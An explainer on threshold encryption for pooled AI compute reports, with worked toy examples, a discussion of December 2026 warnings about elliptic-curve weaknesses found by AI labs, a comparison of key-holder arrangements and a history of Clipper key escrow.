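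| The total for a quarter is open, under quarterly keys | Destroy the key |

Key holders are most likely to disagree about the two events that call for a judgment about trust, a dispute and a possible leak. The holder under suspicion might be the regulator that runs the scheme. The founding rules should therefore let any single key holder or operator demand a new key at least once a year. With ElGamal, a new key places little burden on the others, and replacing keys every quarter makes the demand unnecessary.

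## The December 2026 warnings about elliptic curves

Refreshing, resharing and rekeying are secure only if nobody can calculate a decryption key from its public key. In December 2026, the US government gave reason to doubt this for some widely used encryption, but did not reveal which.

### What the agencies and companies disclosed

On 2 December, the White House's cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the signals intelligence agency NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as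 a stopgap. RSA is an older public-key system that, like Paillier, can be broken by factoring a product of two primes.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said a day later that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this seems to refer to lattice research Anthropic had published in November, not to the undisclosed findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) clarified that those findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

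None of these statements names a broken algorithm.

### Why people suspect 256-bit curves

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the most detailed public guess, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The NSA's advisory lists unapproved algorithms for organizations to look for. The list includes every curve except P-384 and P-521 (the numbers are key lengths in bits), but it leaves out RSA. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody has mentioned a breakthrough in quantum hardware. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin interprets the list the same way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and takes the NSA's acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

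The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not call these algorithms broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems. An agency that only wanted to remind contractors of its rules might have produced much the same list, though that motive would not explain the hurry as well.

There are also leaks and rumors. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that the curve P-256 was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" for results that can fall well short of a practical attack. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Shostack (2026) reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Those guidelines still permit RSA,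 so the public case against it is weak.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects two more specific rumors. John D. Cook has heard speculation that a new algorithm lowers the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Marin Ivezic's sources say the lab involved expects to need at least six months to demonstrate its attack.

If Cook's rumor is right, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The Bitcoin network performed roughly that many hash calculations every half day in 2025, although a step on a curve takes far more computation than a hash. P-384 would fall from 2¹⁹² steps to 2¹²⁸, the figure everyone had expected for P-256. That would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384, but someone could also have invented the rumor to fit the NSA's list.

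### Why splitting the key doesn't help

Splitting the key protects operators from the key holders, but not from an outsider who can calculate the whole private key from the public key.

In the ElGamal example, the public key was 18, with g = 2 and p = 23. Anyone can try successive powers of 2 until they reach 2⁶ = 18 (mod 23), which gives them the decryption key, 6. With that key they can open every report without any key holder taking part, and nothing unusual would appear in the public log. A 5-of-5 arrangement would therefore be no safer than a single key held by one person.

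The correctness of the totals is more robust. The Chaum–Pedersen proofs would expose a wrong partial decryption even from a key holder that could compute discrete logarithms. An attacker could forge an operator's signature that relied on a weakened curve, but only once the attack worked, and operators can switch to a post-quantum signature before then.

### Which problem to rely on

| Option | Steps for the best published attack | Size of a ciphertext |
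|---|---|---|
| ElGamal on a 256-bit curve | 2¹²⁸ | about 500 bits |
| ElGamal on P-384 | 2¹⁹² | about 770 bits |
| ElGamal modulo a 4,096-bit prime, with a 256-bit q | 2¹²⁸ | 8,192 bits |
| ElGamal modulo a 4,096-bit prime, with a 4,095-bit q | about 2¹⁵⁰ | 8,192 bits |
| Paillier with a 3,072-bit N | about 2¹²⁸ | 6,144 bits |

There is no good reason to use a 256-bit curve in a new scheme. The main advantage of such a curve is small ciphertexts, which are unnecessary for five reports a quarter. Moving to P-384 requires little more than a change of parameters, but P-384 relies on the same kind of mathematics as the smaller curve, and Valsorda regards it only as an interim solution.

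Working modulo a large prime, as ElectionGuard does, avoids curves. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any attack that only combines and compares a group's elements needs about √q steps. An attack that beats this on a curve must therefore exploit something about curves, so it may not work against whole numbers modulo a prime. The NSA's list includes "deprecated Diffie-Hellman groups", which use such numbers, but Valsorda takes this to mean old groups that hardly anyone still uses.

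A cautious designer could also replace ElectionGuard's 256-bit q with one that is a single bit shorter than p, as in the toy example, where p = 23 and q = 11. Published internet standards contain suitable primes. Exponents would be 16 times as long, which would slow everything down, but not enough to matter for one total per quarter.

For Paillier, the factoring news is fairly reassuring. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. But the NSA's approval of 3,072-bit RSA applies to Paillier only by analogy. The line that Valsorda quotes concerns root keys, which are at the top of a chain of digital certificates. A root key only signs, so it must stay secure until its owner replaces it, whereas a Paillier ciphertext must stay secure for as long as the figure inside is sensitive.

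Factoring and discrete logarithms modulo a prime are also closely related, and the fastest known attacks on both use the number field sieve. If AI makes progress on one, the other will probably weaken too. A large quantum computer would break every option in the table.

### Reports that somebody has already copied

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Normally they have to intercept it first, but anyone could download all the ciphertexts from a public log of compute reports, along with the name of the operator that signed each one.

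Neither rekeying nor destroying the old shares protects these copies, since an attacker who can calculate the old key doesn't need any shares.

How much this matters depends on how long a figure stays sensitive. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't. A cloud company's chip-hours from one quarter are probably of little use to a competitor after five or ten years. A state that exceeded a treaty limit might worry about exposure for longer. But if Ivezic's sources are right, someone could demonstrate the attack in mid-2027, when even a commercial figure from early that year would still be sensitive.

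### Keeping the ciphertexts off the log

Operators could restrict the log to people who need it, but that would include the operators themselves, who use it to check the total and are the competitors most interested in each other's figures. A stricter version would give the ciphertexts only to the key holders and publish just a hash of each report. An operator could then confirm that its own report had arrived unaltered, but it would have to trust the key holders to multiply the reports correctly.

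Operators should in any case send their reports through connections with post-quantum encryption. The usual choice is ML-KEM, a NIST standard. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare. Such connections stop eavesdroppers from collecting ciphertexts in transit, but they do not protect ciphertexts in a log that anyone can read.

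A more thorough remedy is to publish commitments instead of ciphertexts. A commitment fixes a figure without containing enough information to recover it. Torben Pedersen's version is

C = g^m · k^r,

where m is the figure, r is random, and k is a second public number chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is. In the toy group, let g = 2 and k = 3. An operator that reports 2 with r = 1 publishes 2² · 3 = 12. But 2³ · 3⁵ is also 12 modulo 23, so the figure could equally be 3, with r = 5. Every figure from 0 to 10 fits the same commitment with some r, and all of them are equally likely. Unlimited computing power can't find the right one.

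Commitments add up just as ElGamal ciphertexts do. Suppose the operators report 2, 3 and 4 with the random numbers 1, 4 and 5.

| | Figure | r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Operator B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Operator C | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Combined | 9 | 10 | 2 |

Once the key holders announce a total of 9 and a combined r of 10, anyone can check that 2⁹ · 3¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 2, matching the product of the three commitments. Édouard Cuvelier, Olivier Pereira and Thomas Peters proposed public records of this kind for elections in 2013.

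The key holders still need a private way to learn the two sums. Operators could encrypt m and r for them with threshold Paillier, which can handle the long random numbers, but a future attack would still decrypt any leaked ciphertexts.

With so few participants, they could instead skip the encrypted sum and use Shamir's method directly. In a 2-of-3 arrangement with arithmetic modulo 11, the operators hide 2, 3 and 4 in the lines 2 + 5x, 3 + x and 4 + 7x, and send each key holder one point from every line:

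1. The first key holder receives 7, 4 and 0, which add up to 0 modulo 11. The second receives 1, 5 and 7, which add up to 2.
2. Each publishes only its sum.
3. With the weights 2 and −1, the two sums give 2 · 0 − 2 = −2, or 9 modulo 11, the correct total.

The operators share their random numbers in the same way. To read one report in a 3-of-5 arrangement, an eavesdropper would have to break the ML-KEM connections to three key holders. Five operators and five key holders need 25 private messages per quarter, which is manageable. A dishonest quorum could still combine its points to read a single report, so the key holders have to enforce the rule against that and delete the points afterwards.

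But a Pedersen commitment is only as binding as the discrete logarithm problem is hard. An operator that discovered that k = 2⁸ could calculate that the commitment 12 also fits the figure 3, and claim in a dispute two years later that it had reported 3. With ElGamal, by contrast, a powerful enough attacker can read the figure, but nobody can change it. No scheme can make both secrecy and binding unconditional. For compute reports, secrecy seems the better one to make permanent, because a leak can't be undone, while operators can move to new commitments before forgery becomes practical. They should still build the commitments on something stronger than a 256-bit curve.

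### Adding with lattices

ML-KEM cannot replace ElGamal for encrypted sums. It delivers a random key to one recipient, and its decryption procedure rejects any altered ciphertext, including one that has had another added to it. However, the mathematics behind ML-KEM can also produce encrypted sums.

It relies on a problem called learning with errors. Given enough equations with the same unknowns, anyone can solve them with school algebra. But if each equation is off by a small random error, nobody knows an efficient way to solve them once there are hundreds or thousands of unknowns. The problem is equivalent to finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions.

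A toy version with a single unknown has no security, but it shows how the sum works. All arithmetic is modulo 10,000, and everyone knows the number a = 4,321.

Each of three key holders picks a small secret share and a small error, multiplies a by the share, adds the error and publishes the result. With the shares 1, 3 and −1 and the errors 1, −1 and 1, they publish 4,322, 2,962 and 5,680. These add up to the joint public key, b = 2,964. The decryption key is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, which nobody has calculated. As in the simple ElGamal protocol, the holders should post hashes of their values first, so that the last one can't choose the joint key.

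To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a small r and two small errors, e₁ and e₂, and publishes

u = a · r + e₁ and v = b · r + e₂ + 100m.

| | Figure | r | e₁, e₂ | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 2 | 2 | 1, −1 | 8,643 | 6,127 |
| Operator B | 3 | −1 | 0, 1 | 5,679 | 7,337 |
| Operator C | 4 | 1 | −1, 2 | 4,320 | 3,366 |
| Sum of the reports | 9 | 2 | 0, 2 | 8,642 | 6,830 |

Someone with the whole key would calculate 6,830 − 3 · 8,642, which is 904 modulo 10,000. The extra 4 is accumulated error. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes it and leaves 900, so the total is 9.

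For a partial decryption, each key holder multiplies 8,642 by its share and adds fresh noise before publishing the result. Without the noise, the second holder would publish 5,926, and anyone could divide that by 8,642 to find its share. ElGamal doesn't need this noise because the share is protected in an exponent. If the holders add 7, −12 and 11, they publish 8,649, 5,914 and 1,369, which sum to 5,932 modulo 10,000. Subtracting this from 6,830 gives 898, which still rounds to 900.

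The masking noise also has to hide the accumulated error, because that error depends partly on the key. A common rule is to make the noise about 2⁴⁰ times as large as the error. For a total in chip-hours, the modulus then needs about 33 bits for the total, 15 for the ordinary error and 40 for the masking, or about 90 in all. A standard parameter set with 4,096 unknowns and a 109-bit modulus would be large enough. A ciphertext would take up about 110 kilobytes, some 100 times as much as in ElectionGuard, but it could hold thousands of figures at once. Encryption and decryption take milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

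Shamir's method works poorly with lattice-based encryption because its weights multiply the noise as well as the shares. For a 3-of-5 arrangement, the ten-key version works better because the quorum only has to add ten partial decryptions, one for each key.

The proofs are the least mature part. An operator would have to prove that both its figure and its errors are small, because a large error could spoil the total. Key holders would have to prove that their masking noise is small too. Such proofs exist, but they are longer and more complicated than Chaum–Pedersen proofs, and fewer people have worked with them. Google's system for phone statistics shows that lattice-based sums can work in practice, though it also relies on protected hardware.

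There is no standard for threshold sums yet. NIST's threshold cryptography project included homomorphic encryption in the 2025 draft of its call for submissions, but the project is collecting designs for study, so a standard is probably years away.

### What the November lattice results change

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that an internal Claude model had found on structured lattices. ML-KEM uses these lattices, which save space by generating a large table of coefficients from short lists of n numbers. A panel of cryptographers examined the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest version of ML-KEM.

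The panel's assessment does not discuss homomorphic encryption, but one of its footnotes suggests that the result matters more for homomorphic schemes than for ML-KEM. The attack gains its advantage as n grows. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and increases security by using more lists, while homomorphic schemes usually use one long list, with n at 4,096 or more.

Under the older attacks, doubling n roughly doubled the number of bits of security, with everything else fixed. The new attack takes about n^(c · log n) steps for some constant c, so the number of bits grows with the square of log n. Doubling n from 4,096 to 8,192 then adds only about 17% more bits. This formula can't give actual security levels, because c is unknown and evidently large. But it does mean designers can't count on simply increasing n if the attack improves, as the panel expects.

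This is a reason to consider unstructured lattices, not to stay with ElGamal or Paillier, which a far smaller quantum computer would break. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened their theoretical foundation.

Unstructured lattices are usually less efficient, but that hardly matters for five operators with one figure each. With the same parameters, the table of coefficients would have 4,096 rows and columns and fill about 230 megabytes. Every participant could generate it from a short public seed, so nobody would have to send it. A ciphertext with one figure would contain 4,097 numbers of 109 bits, or about 56 kilobytes, half the size of the structured one. A structured lattice is worth using only when each report carries many figures.

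CIRG also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For sums, each operator can split its figure into two random parts and encrypt each part under a different scheme. For example, the operator could use parts whose sum has the same last six digits as the figure.

| | Figure | Part under ElGamal | Part under the lattice scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 2,200 | 731,204 | 270,996 |
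| Operator B | 1,800 | 118,530 | 883,270 |
| Operator C | 1,500 | 564,077 | 437,423 |
| Total | 5,500 | 1,413,811 | 1,591,689 |

The key holders decrypt both totals and add them to get 3,005,500, whose last six digits give the correct answer, 5,500. An attacker who breaks only one scheme sees random six-digit numbers. The operators would need a more complicated range proof, because neither part shows whether the figure is plausible. The key holders would also have to look after two sets of shares. But a flaw in the newer lattice software would expose the figures only if somebody could also break ElGamal.

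## A regulator, an auditor and five operators: who can decrypt what

Stronger encryption protects the reports from outsiders, but insiders who hold enough key shares can still decrypt a report. The choice of key holders determines which insiders can do this. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of US encryption policy, treats this choice as a matter of policy, not mathematics. Requiring more parties to consent guards against improper access but makes legitimate access more cumbersome.

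In the running example, five operators report 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 billion chip-hours. Seven parties could hold shares of the decryption key: the regulator that wants the total, an auditor that oversees the regulator, and the five operators. The regulator and the auditor are "the two officials" below, although the auditor might be a private firm.

A quorum can't decrypt an individual report if at least one of its members recalculates the encrypted total before decrypting and refuses to decrypt anything else. A group of key holders can block decryption of the total if the remaining key holders can't form a quorum.

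### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can open one report | Smallest group that can block the total | Effect of one lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody can decrypt |
| Regulator and auditor, both needed | Both officials | Either official | Nobody can decrypt |
| 2-of-3: regulator, auditor and an operators' body | Any two | Any two | The other two must both take part |
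| Flat 4-of-7 | Any four | Any four | Any four of the other six can decrypt |
| Nested: regulator, auditor and any two of five operators | Both officials and two operators | Either official, or any four operators | An official's share: nobody can decrypt. An operator's share: any two of the other four can take part |
| All seven | All seven | Anyone | Nobody can decrypt |

A regulator with the whole key could read every operator's figures, as the European Commission can read data centers' energy figures. The encryption would then protect the operators only from one another and from the public.

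If decryption also requires the auditor's share of the key, the regulator can't read a report alone. But the two can still decrypt reports together without the operators' consent, and the operators might never find out.

The 2-of-3 arrangement gives one key share to a joint body of the operators, such as a trade association. The regulator can no longer block the total, because the auditor and the association can decrypt it without the regulator. They could also read any report without the regulator's knowledge, so each operator would have to trust an association that its rivals help to run. The association could reduce this problem by splitting its share among the five operators, so that at least three of them must agree to use it. Opening a report without the regulator would then take the auditor and three operators.

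If all seven parties must take part, nobody can decrypt an operator's report without that operator's key share. No other arrangement in the table gives an operator this protection. However, it also lets a single operator block decryption of the total.

### Counting the quorums in a flat 4-of-7

In a flat arrangement, all the shares count equally. The seven key holders can form 35 different groups of four, and 15 of those groups could decrypt the first operator's report without its help.

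| Members of the quorum | All quorums | Quorums without the first operator |
|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 5 | 1 |
| One official and three operators | 20 | 8 |
| Both officials and two operators | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 15 |

Five of the 35 quorums contain no official, so operators could decrypt a rival's report without the regulator or the auditor knowing. With exactly five reporting companies, this adds little risk. The only such quorum that excludes a given operator consists of its four rivals, who could already find its figure by subtracting their own from the published total. The key would only let them learn the figure before the total was published, or for a quarter when no total was published.

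Quorums without an official matter far more if 20 companies report and only five of them hold shares. Any four of those five could then read the individual reports of the other 16 companies, which they could not work out from the total.

With five companies, the greater danger is an official conspiring with three operators. The three smallest operators can tell from the total only that the two largest used 4.0 billion chip-hours together. With the auditor's help, they could learn that one used 2.2 billion and the other 1.8 billion.

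A regulator may dislike the flat arrangement for a different reason. Any four operators can decrypt any ciphertext or block any decryption, while the regulator and the auditor together can do neither.

### A key in two layers

The nested arrangement requires both the regulator and the auditor in every quorum. It combines additive sharing with Shamir's method. The small ElGamal example illustrates this with a decryption key of 6, exponents modulo 11, and an aggregate ciphertext of (12, 8).

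1. Split the key into three parts that add up to it: 3 + 5 + 9 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The regulator takes the 3 and the auditor takes the 5.
2. Share the 9 among the operators so that any two of them can use it. On the line 9 + 3x, the five operators get 1, 4, 7, 10 and 2.
3. To decrypt, the regulator publishes 12³ = 3 and the auditor publishes 12⁵ = 18, both modulo 23.
4. Two operators join in, for example the second and the fourth. They publish 12⁴ = 13 and 12¹⁰ = 2. Their weights in Shamir's method are 2 and −1, so anyone can calculate 13²/2 = 4. This is 12⁹, the partial decryption for the operators' part.
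5. The product 3 · 18 · 4 leaves a remainder of 9, the same mask as before, so the total is again 9.

If the auditor stays away, the others lack the 18 and can't calculate the mask. Nor can they if only one operator takes part.

No dealer has to know the whole key. The regulator and the auditor can each make an ordinary key pair, and the operators can create their part with Pedersen's protocol. The operators must prove that they know their final shares, as trustees do in Belenios, because otherwise all five together could choose the joint key.

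The operators can also use replicated secret sharing, which suits lattice-based encryption better. For this rule they need only five small keys, and each operator lacks a different one.

Josh Benaloh and Jerry Leichter showed in 1988 that nesting can enforce any rule under which a quorum remains a quorum when more people join it. For example, a scheme could require one official from each of three countries, or any two operators that don't belong to the same parent company.

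### What the officials' veto costs

The nested key has ten smallest quorums, one for each pair of operators. Six of them leave out any given operator, so a dishonest regulator and auditor would need help from two of the other four operators to decrypt its figure. Raising the operators' threshold from two to three would require a third accomplice, but any three operators could then block the total.

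With a threshold of two, four operators must refuse together to block decryption. This gives them little new power, because if four of the five sent no reports, the total would be one company's figure and the key holders should refuse to decrypt it.

Each official's veto is a more serious weakness. A minister who expects an embarrassing total might order the regulator to block it, even though the regulator itself has little reason to block a statistic it asked for. An official could also lose its share. At the 1% loss rate from the IACR comparison, the nested key would fail 1.99% of the time, compared with 6.8% for a key that requires all seven shares and about 0.00003% for a flat 4-of-7 key.

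A compromise is to let either official represent both. The key then has two additive parts. Each official holds a copy of one, and any three of the five operators can use the other. Operators still can't decrypt without an official, and blocking the total takes both officials or any three operators. But a dishonest auditor and three operators could now read a report without the regulator.

### An auditor who is not independent

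All these counts assume that the key holders make their own decisions. The auditor is the most likely exception. The regulator might appoint it, set its budget or decide whether to renew its contract. If the operators pay for the audit instead, the auditor might not want to upset them, and if it is a large accounting firm, some of them may already be its clients.

| Arrangement | Who can open a report if the auditor obeys the regulator | Who can open a report if the auditor obeys the operators |
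|---|---|---|
| Both officials needed | The regulator | The regulator, with the operators' consent |
| 2-of-3 | The regulator | The operators' body |
| Flat 4-of-7 | The regulator and two operators | Three operators |
| Nested | The regulator and two operators | The regulator and two operators |
| All seven | The regulator and all five operators | The regulator and all five operators |

A dependent auditor weakens the 2-of-3 arrangement most, because whoever controls the auditor can read everything. Among the arrangements that don't need all seven parties, it weakens the nested one least. The number of parties who must cooperate falls from four to three, but neither the regulator nor the operators can decrypt without the other. However, an auditor that obeyed the operators could block the total on their behalf.

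An auditor could be fairly independent if a legislature or a court appointed it for a fixed term and a levy on all operators paid for it, at a rate that neither the operators nor the regulator could change. Many countries already have a public audit office that reports to the legislature, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States.

Operators can depend on others too. Two of them might merge, or one might earn much of its revenue from government contracts. The founding rules should require key holders to disclose such ties. A vendor that supplied all seven devices could defeat every arrangement in the table. Benaloh and colleagues found that such dependence is normal in elections.

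### Clipper: two agencies under one President

The US government faced the question of independent key holders in 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key so it could listen in when it had legal authority. It split each copy between two agencies, called escrow agents. Clipper was meant to expose individual conversations on request, whereas a compute-reporting scheme is meant to expose no individual report, but users had the same worry about who held the shares.

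*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes in detail how the keys were held. Smid managed the program and Denning had reviewed it for the government. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the programming equipment split into two components by additive sharing with binary digits. It used the exclusive-or operation, which compares two strings of binary digits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, the components 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011.

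The whole key existed before it was split, so the programming facility was a trusted dealer. Both agencies contributed random numbers to the keys, and officers from both had to be present when the facility programmed the chips, though they weren't allowed to operate the equipment. Each agency then took away one set of encrypted components on floppy disks and kept them in safes. Kammer (1994), in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*, told the Senate that the agencies would file the components by chip number and not track the chips' owners.

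Releasing a key took four steps:

1. Investigators ran an intercepted call through a special decryption device, which revealed the chip's serial number.
2. They sent a written request to both agencies. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), it had to name the people involved, certify that the wiretap was lawful, and state its legal basis and duration. A government attorney on the case also had to vouch for the authorization.
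3. Officers from each agency copied the chip's component to a disk and took it to the investigators.
4. The decryption device combined the components and decrypted the calls. When the authorization ended, the investigators had to erase the key and confirm this to both agencies.

The agencies therefore released their shares to the investigators' device, which combined them into the whole key. Until someone erased the key, the device could decrypt every call the telephone made or received. NIST (1994) told the Senate that in the prototype a person had to erase it. Threshold decryption avoids this weakness because it never assembles the whole key.

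The main objection to the custody arrangement was that both agencies, NIST in the Department of Commerce and a division of the Treasury, were in the executive branch. The National Research Council pointed out that everyone in that branch ultimately answers to the President, so corruption at the top could spread to both agencies. It recalled that past administrations had tried to use the tax authority, another part of the Treasury, to harass political enemies. The Treasury also had a conflict of interest, because it could conduct some wiretaps itself.

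The family key, a second secret that the chips shared, was an even clearer case. It decrypted the serial numbers but not the conversations. NIST told the Senate that the Department of Justice held one half of the key and the FBI the other, although the FBI is part of the Department of Justice.

The government first replied that the Department of Justice had chosen the two agencies because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly to wiretap requests. The department argued that strict procedures would govern every release, and promised to monitor compliance.

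Not everyone in the government found this convincing. *FLASH* (McCandlish, 1994) reports that six days after the announcement, Vice President Al Gore called the choice a low-level decision. He preferred to have the courts, or perhaps trusted private organizations, hold the keys. The report comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which was campaigning against the chip, but later events are consistent with it. By June, a government working group was considering key holders outside the Cabinet departments. In July, Gore wrote to a member of Congress that a new system for computer networks would have to allow private key holders.

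*Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure* (Hoffman, 1995) lists critics' proposals to add a third key holder from the courts or the private sector, and to let users choose their own key holders. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, another campaign group, wanted to move the keys from the executive branch to the courts. A 1994 bill would have kept them in federal agencies, but not in any agency legally authorized to conduct electronic surveillance. That exclusion would also suit compute reporting, where the auditor should have no use of its own for an operator's figure.

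The National Research Council also found drawbacks in the alternatives. Courts might have to judge misconduct by their own staff. Private companies might cut corners to save money, and criminals might infiltrate them or set them up. The council's best argument for government key holders was that voters can replace a government that abuses its power.

Hoffman reports that 318 of the 320 public comments on the proposed Clipper standard opposed it. By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, some of them without the chip. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the choice of agencies, because people also objected to the secret encryption method and feared that the government would ban the alternatives. There is also no record of the two agencies abusing their position, and they had not yet released a working key when Denning and Smid wrote. But the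 dispute suggests that operators would count a regulator and an auditor in the same government as one party, even if both behaved perfectly.

### What a court can order

Even if shares are moved out of government, private key holders are subject to the laws of the country in which they operate, as the National Research Council noted. If all seven key holders are in one country, a court there could order a quorum of them to decrypt a report, and a legislature could pass a law that made this routine.

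In the United States, the government wouldn't need to do that. It could demand the figure directly from the operator, which Lu considers probably constitutional for routine compute data. Lu also argues that forcing a cloud provider to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment, because it would compel the company to express something in code. This argument would give little protection to a key holder, which already has the software and would only need to run it.

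A split key still affects who finds out when the regulator reads a report. A regulator with the whole key can read one without telling anyone. With a nested key, it must involve the auditor and at least two operators, whose lawyers may object. If it asks the operator directly, the operator knows about the request.

Secrecy orders would weaken this safeguard. According to the National Research Council, one advantage of executive-branch key holders was that a court could more easily forbid them to warn the target of a wiretap. The FBI wanted all key holders to keep requests confidential, and it wanted those for domestic products to operate in the United States and not be foreign companies. Operators protecting their compute figures would instead want some key holders abroad and a rule that every partial decryption must appear on the public log. A court could override that rule, but only for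 key holders within its jurisdiction.

Lu names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant cloud companies, and all three are American. Suppose a European regulator set up a flat 4-of-7 key and four of the five operators were American. A US court could order those four to open any report, and neither European official would have to know. With a nested key, the court would also need the regulator and the auditor, which it couldn't easily compel. The European authorities would need at least one American company to read a report. For any country whose cloud market is mostly foreign-owned, this is probably the strongest argument for nesting.

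The founding rules should also say how key holders comply with a valid order. A key holder that hands over its share, as the Clipper agencies did, can no longer protect any report encrypted under that key. If it provides a partial decryption instead, it helps open only the report named in the order. It can encrypt the partial decryption for the court so that other key holders don't learn a competitor's figure.

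### Which arrangement suits which fear

Operators that mainly fear a curious regulator get the most protection if all seven key holders must take part in decryption. The nested key is the next best choice. Adding an auditor as the only other key holder helps if the operators have good reason to believe that the auditor will refuse improper requests.

A company that mainly fears its competitors should avoid a flat 4-of-7 key, especially if many companies report and only a few hold shares. It should accept a 2-of-3 key only if the auditor is clearly independent of the industry. The nested key and a key that needs only the two officials prevent operators from decrypting anything among themselves.

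If the main fear is that somebody will block the statistic, the flat 4-of-7 key is the safest, since it still works after any three losses or refusals. The 2-of-3 key still works after one. The compromise in which either official can act with three operators still works without one official and two operators.

A key holder that blocks the total does so in public, because its partial decryption is missing from the log. A law can impose a fine for this, whether the holder refused or lost its share. But a quorum that reads a report in secret leaves no trace, so nobody can be fined. Within one country, it therefore makes sense to accept a higher risk of blocking in return for a lower risk of secret reading. For five operators and a national regulator, the nested key looks like the best choice, provided that both officials keep good backups.

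Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under a treaty, two rival states could apply the same idea to reading reports by taking the places of the regulator and the auditor in a nested key. Neither could then read the other's figures alone. But nobody can reliably fine a state, so one that had exceeded its limit could withhold its partial decryption every quarter, and the other members would never see a total. A flat 4-of-7 key, with five neutral states holding the other shares, would prevent this because the two rivals couldn't block the total even together. Any four of the neutral states could then read every report, which the rivals might find easier to accept than trusting each other.
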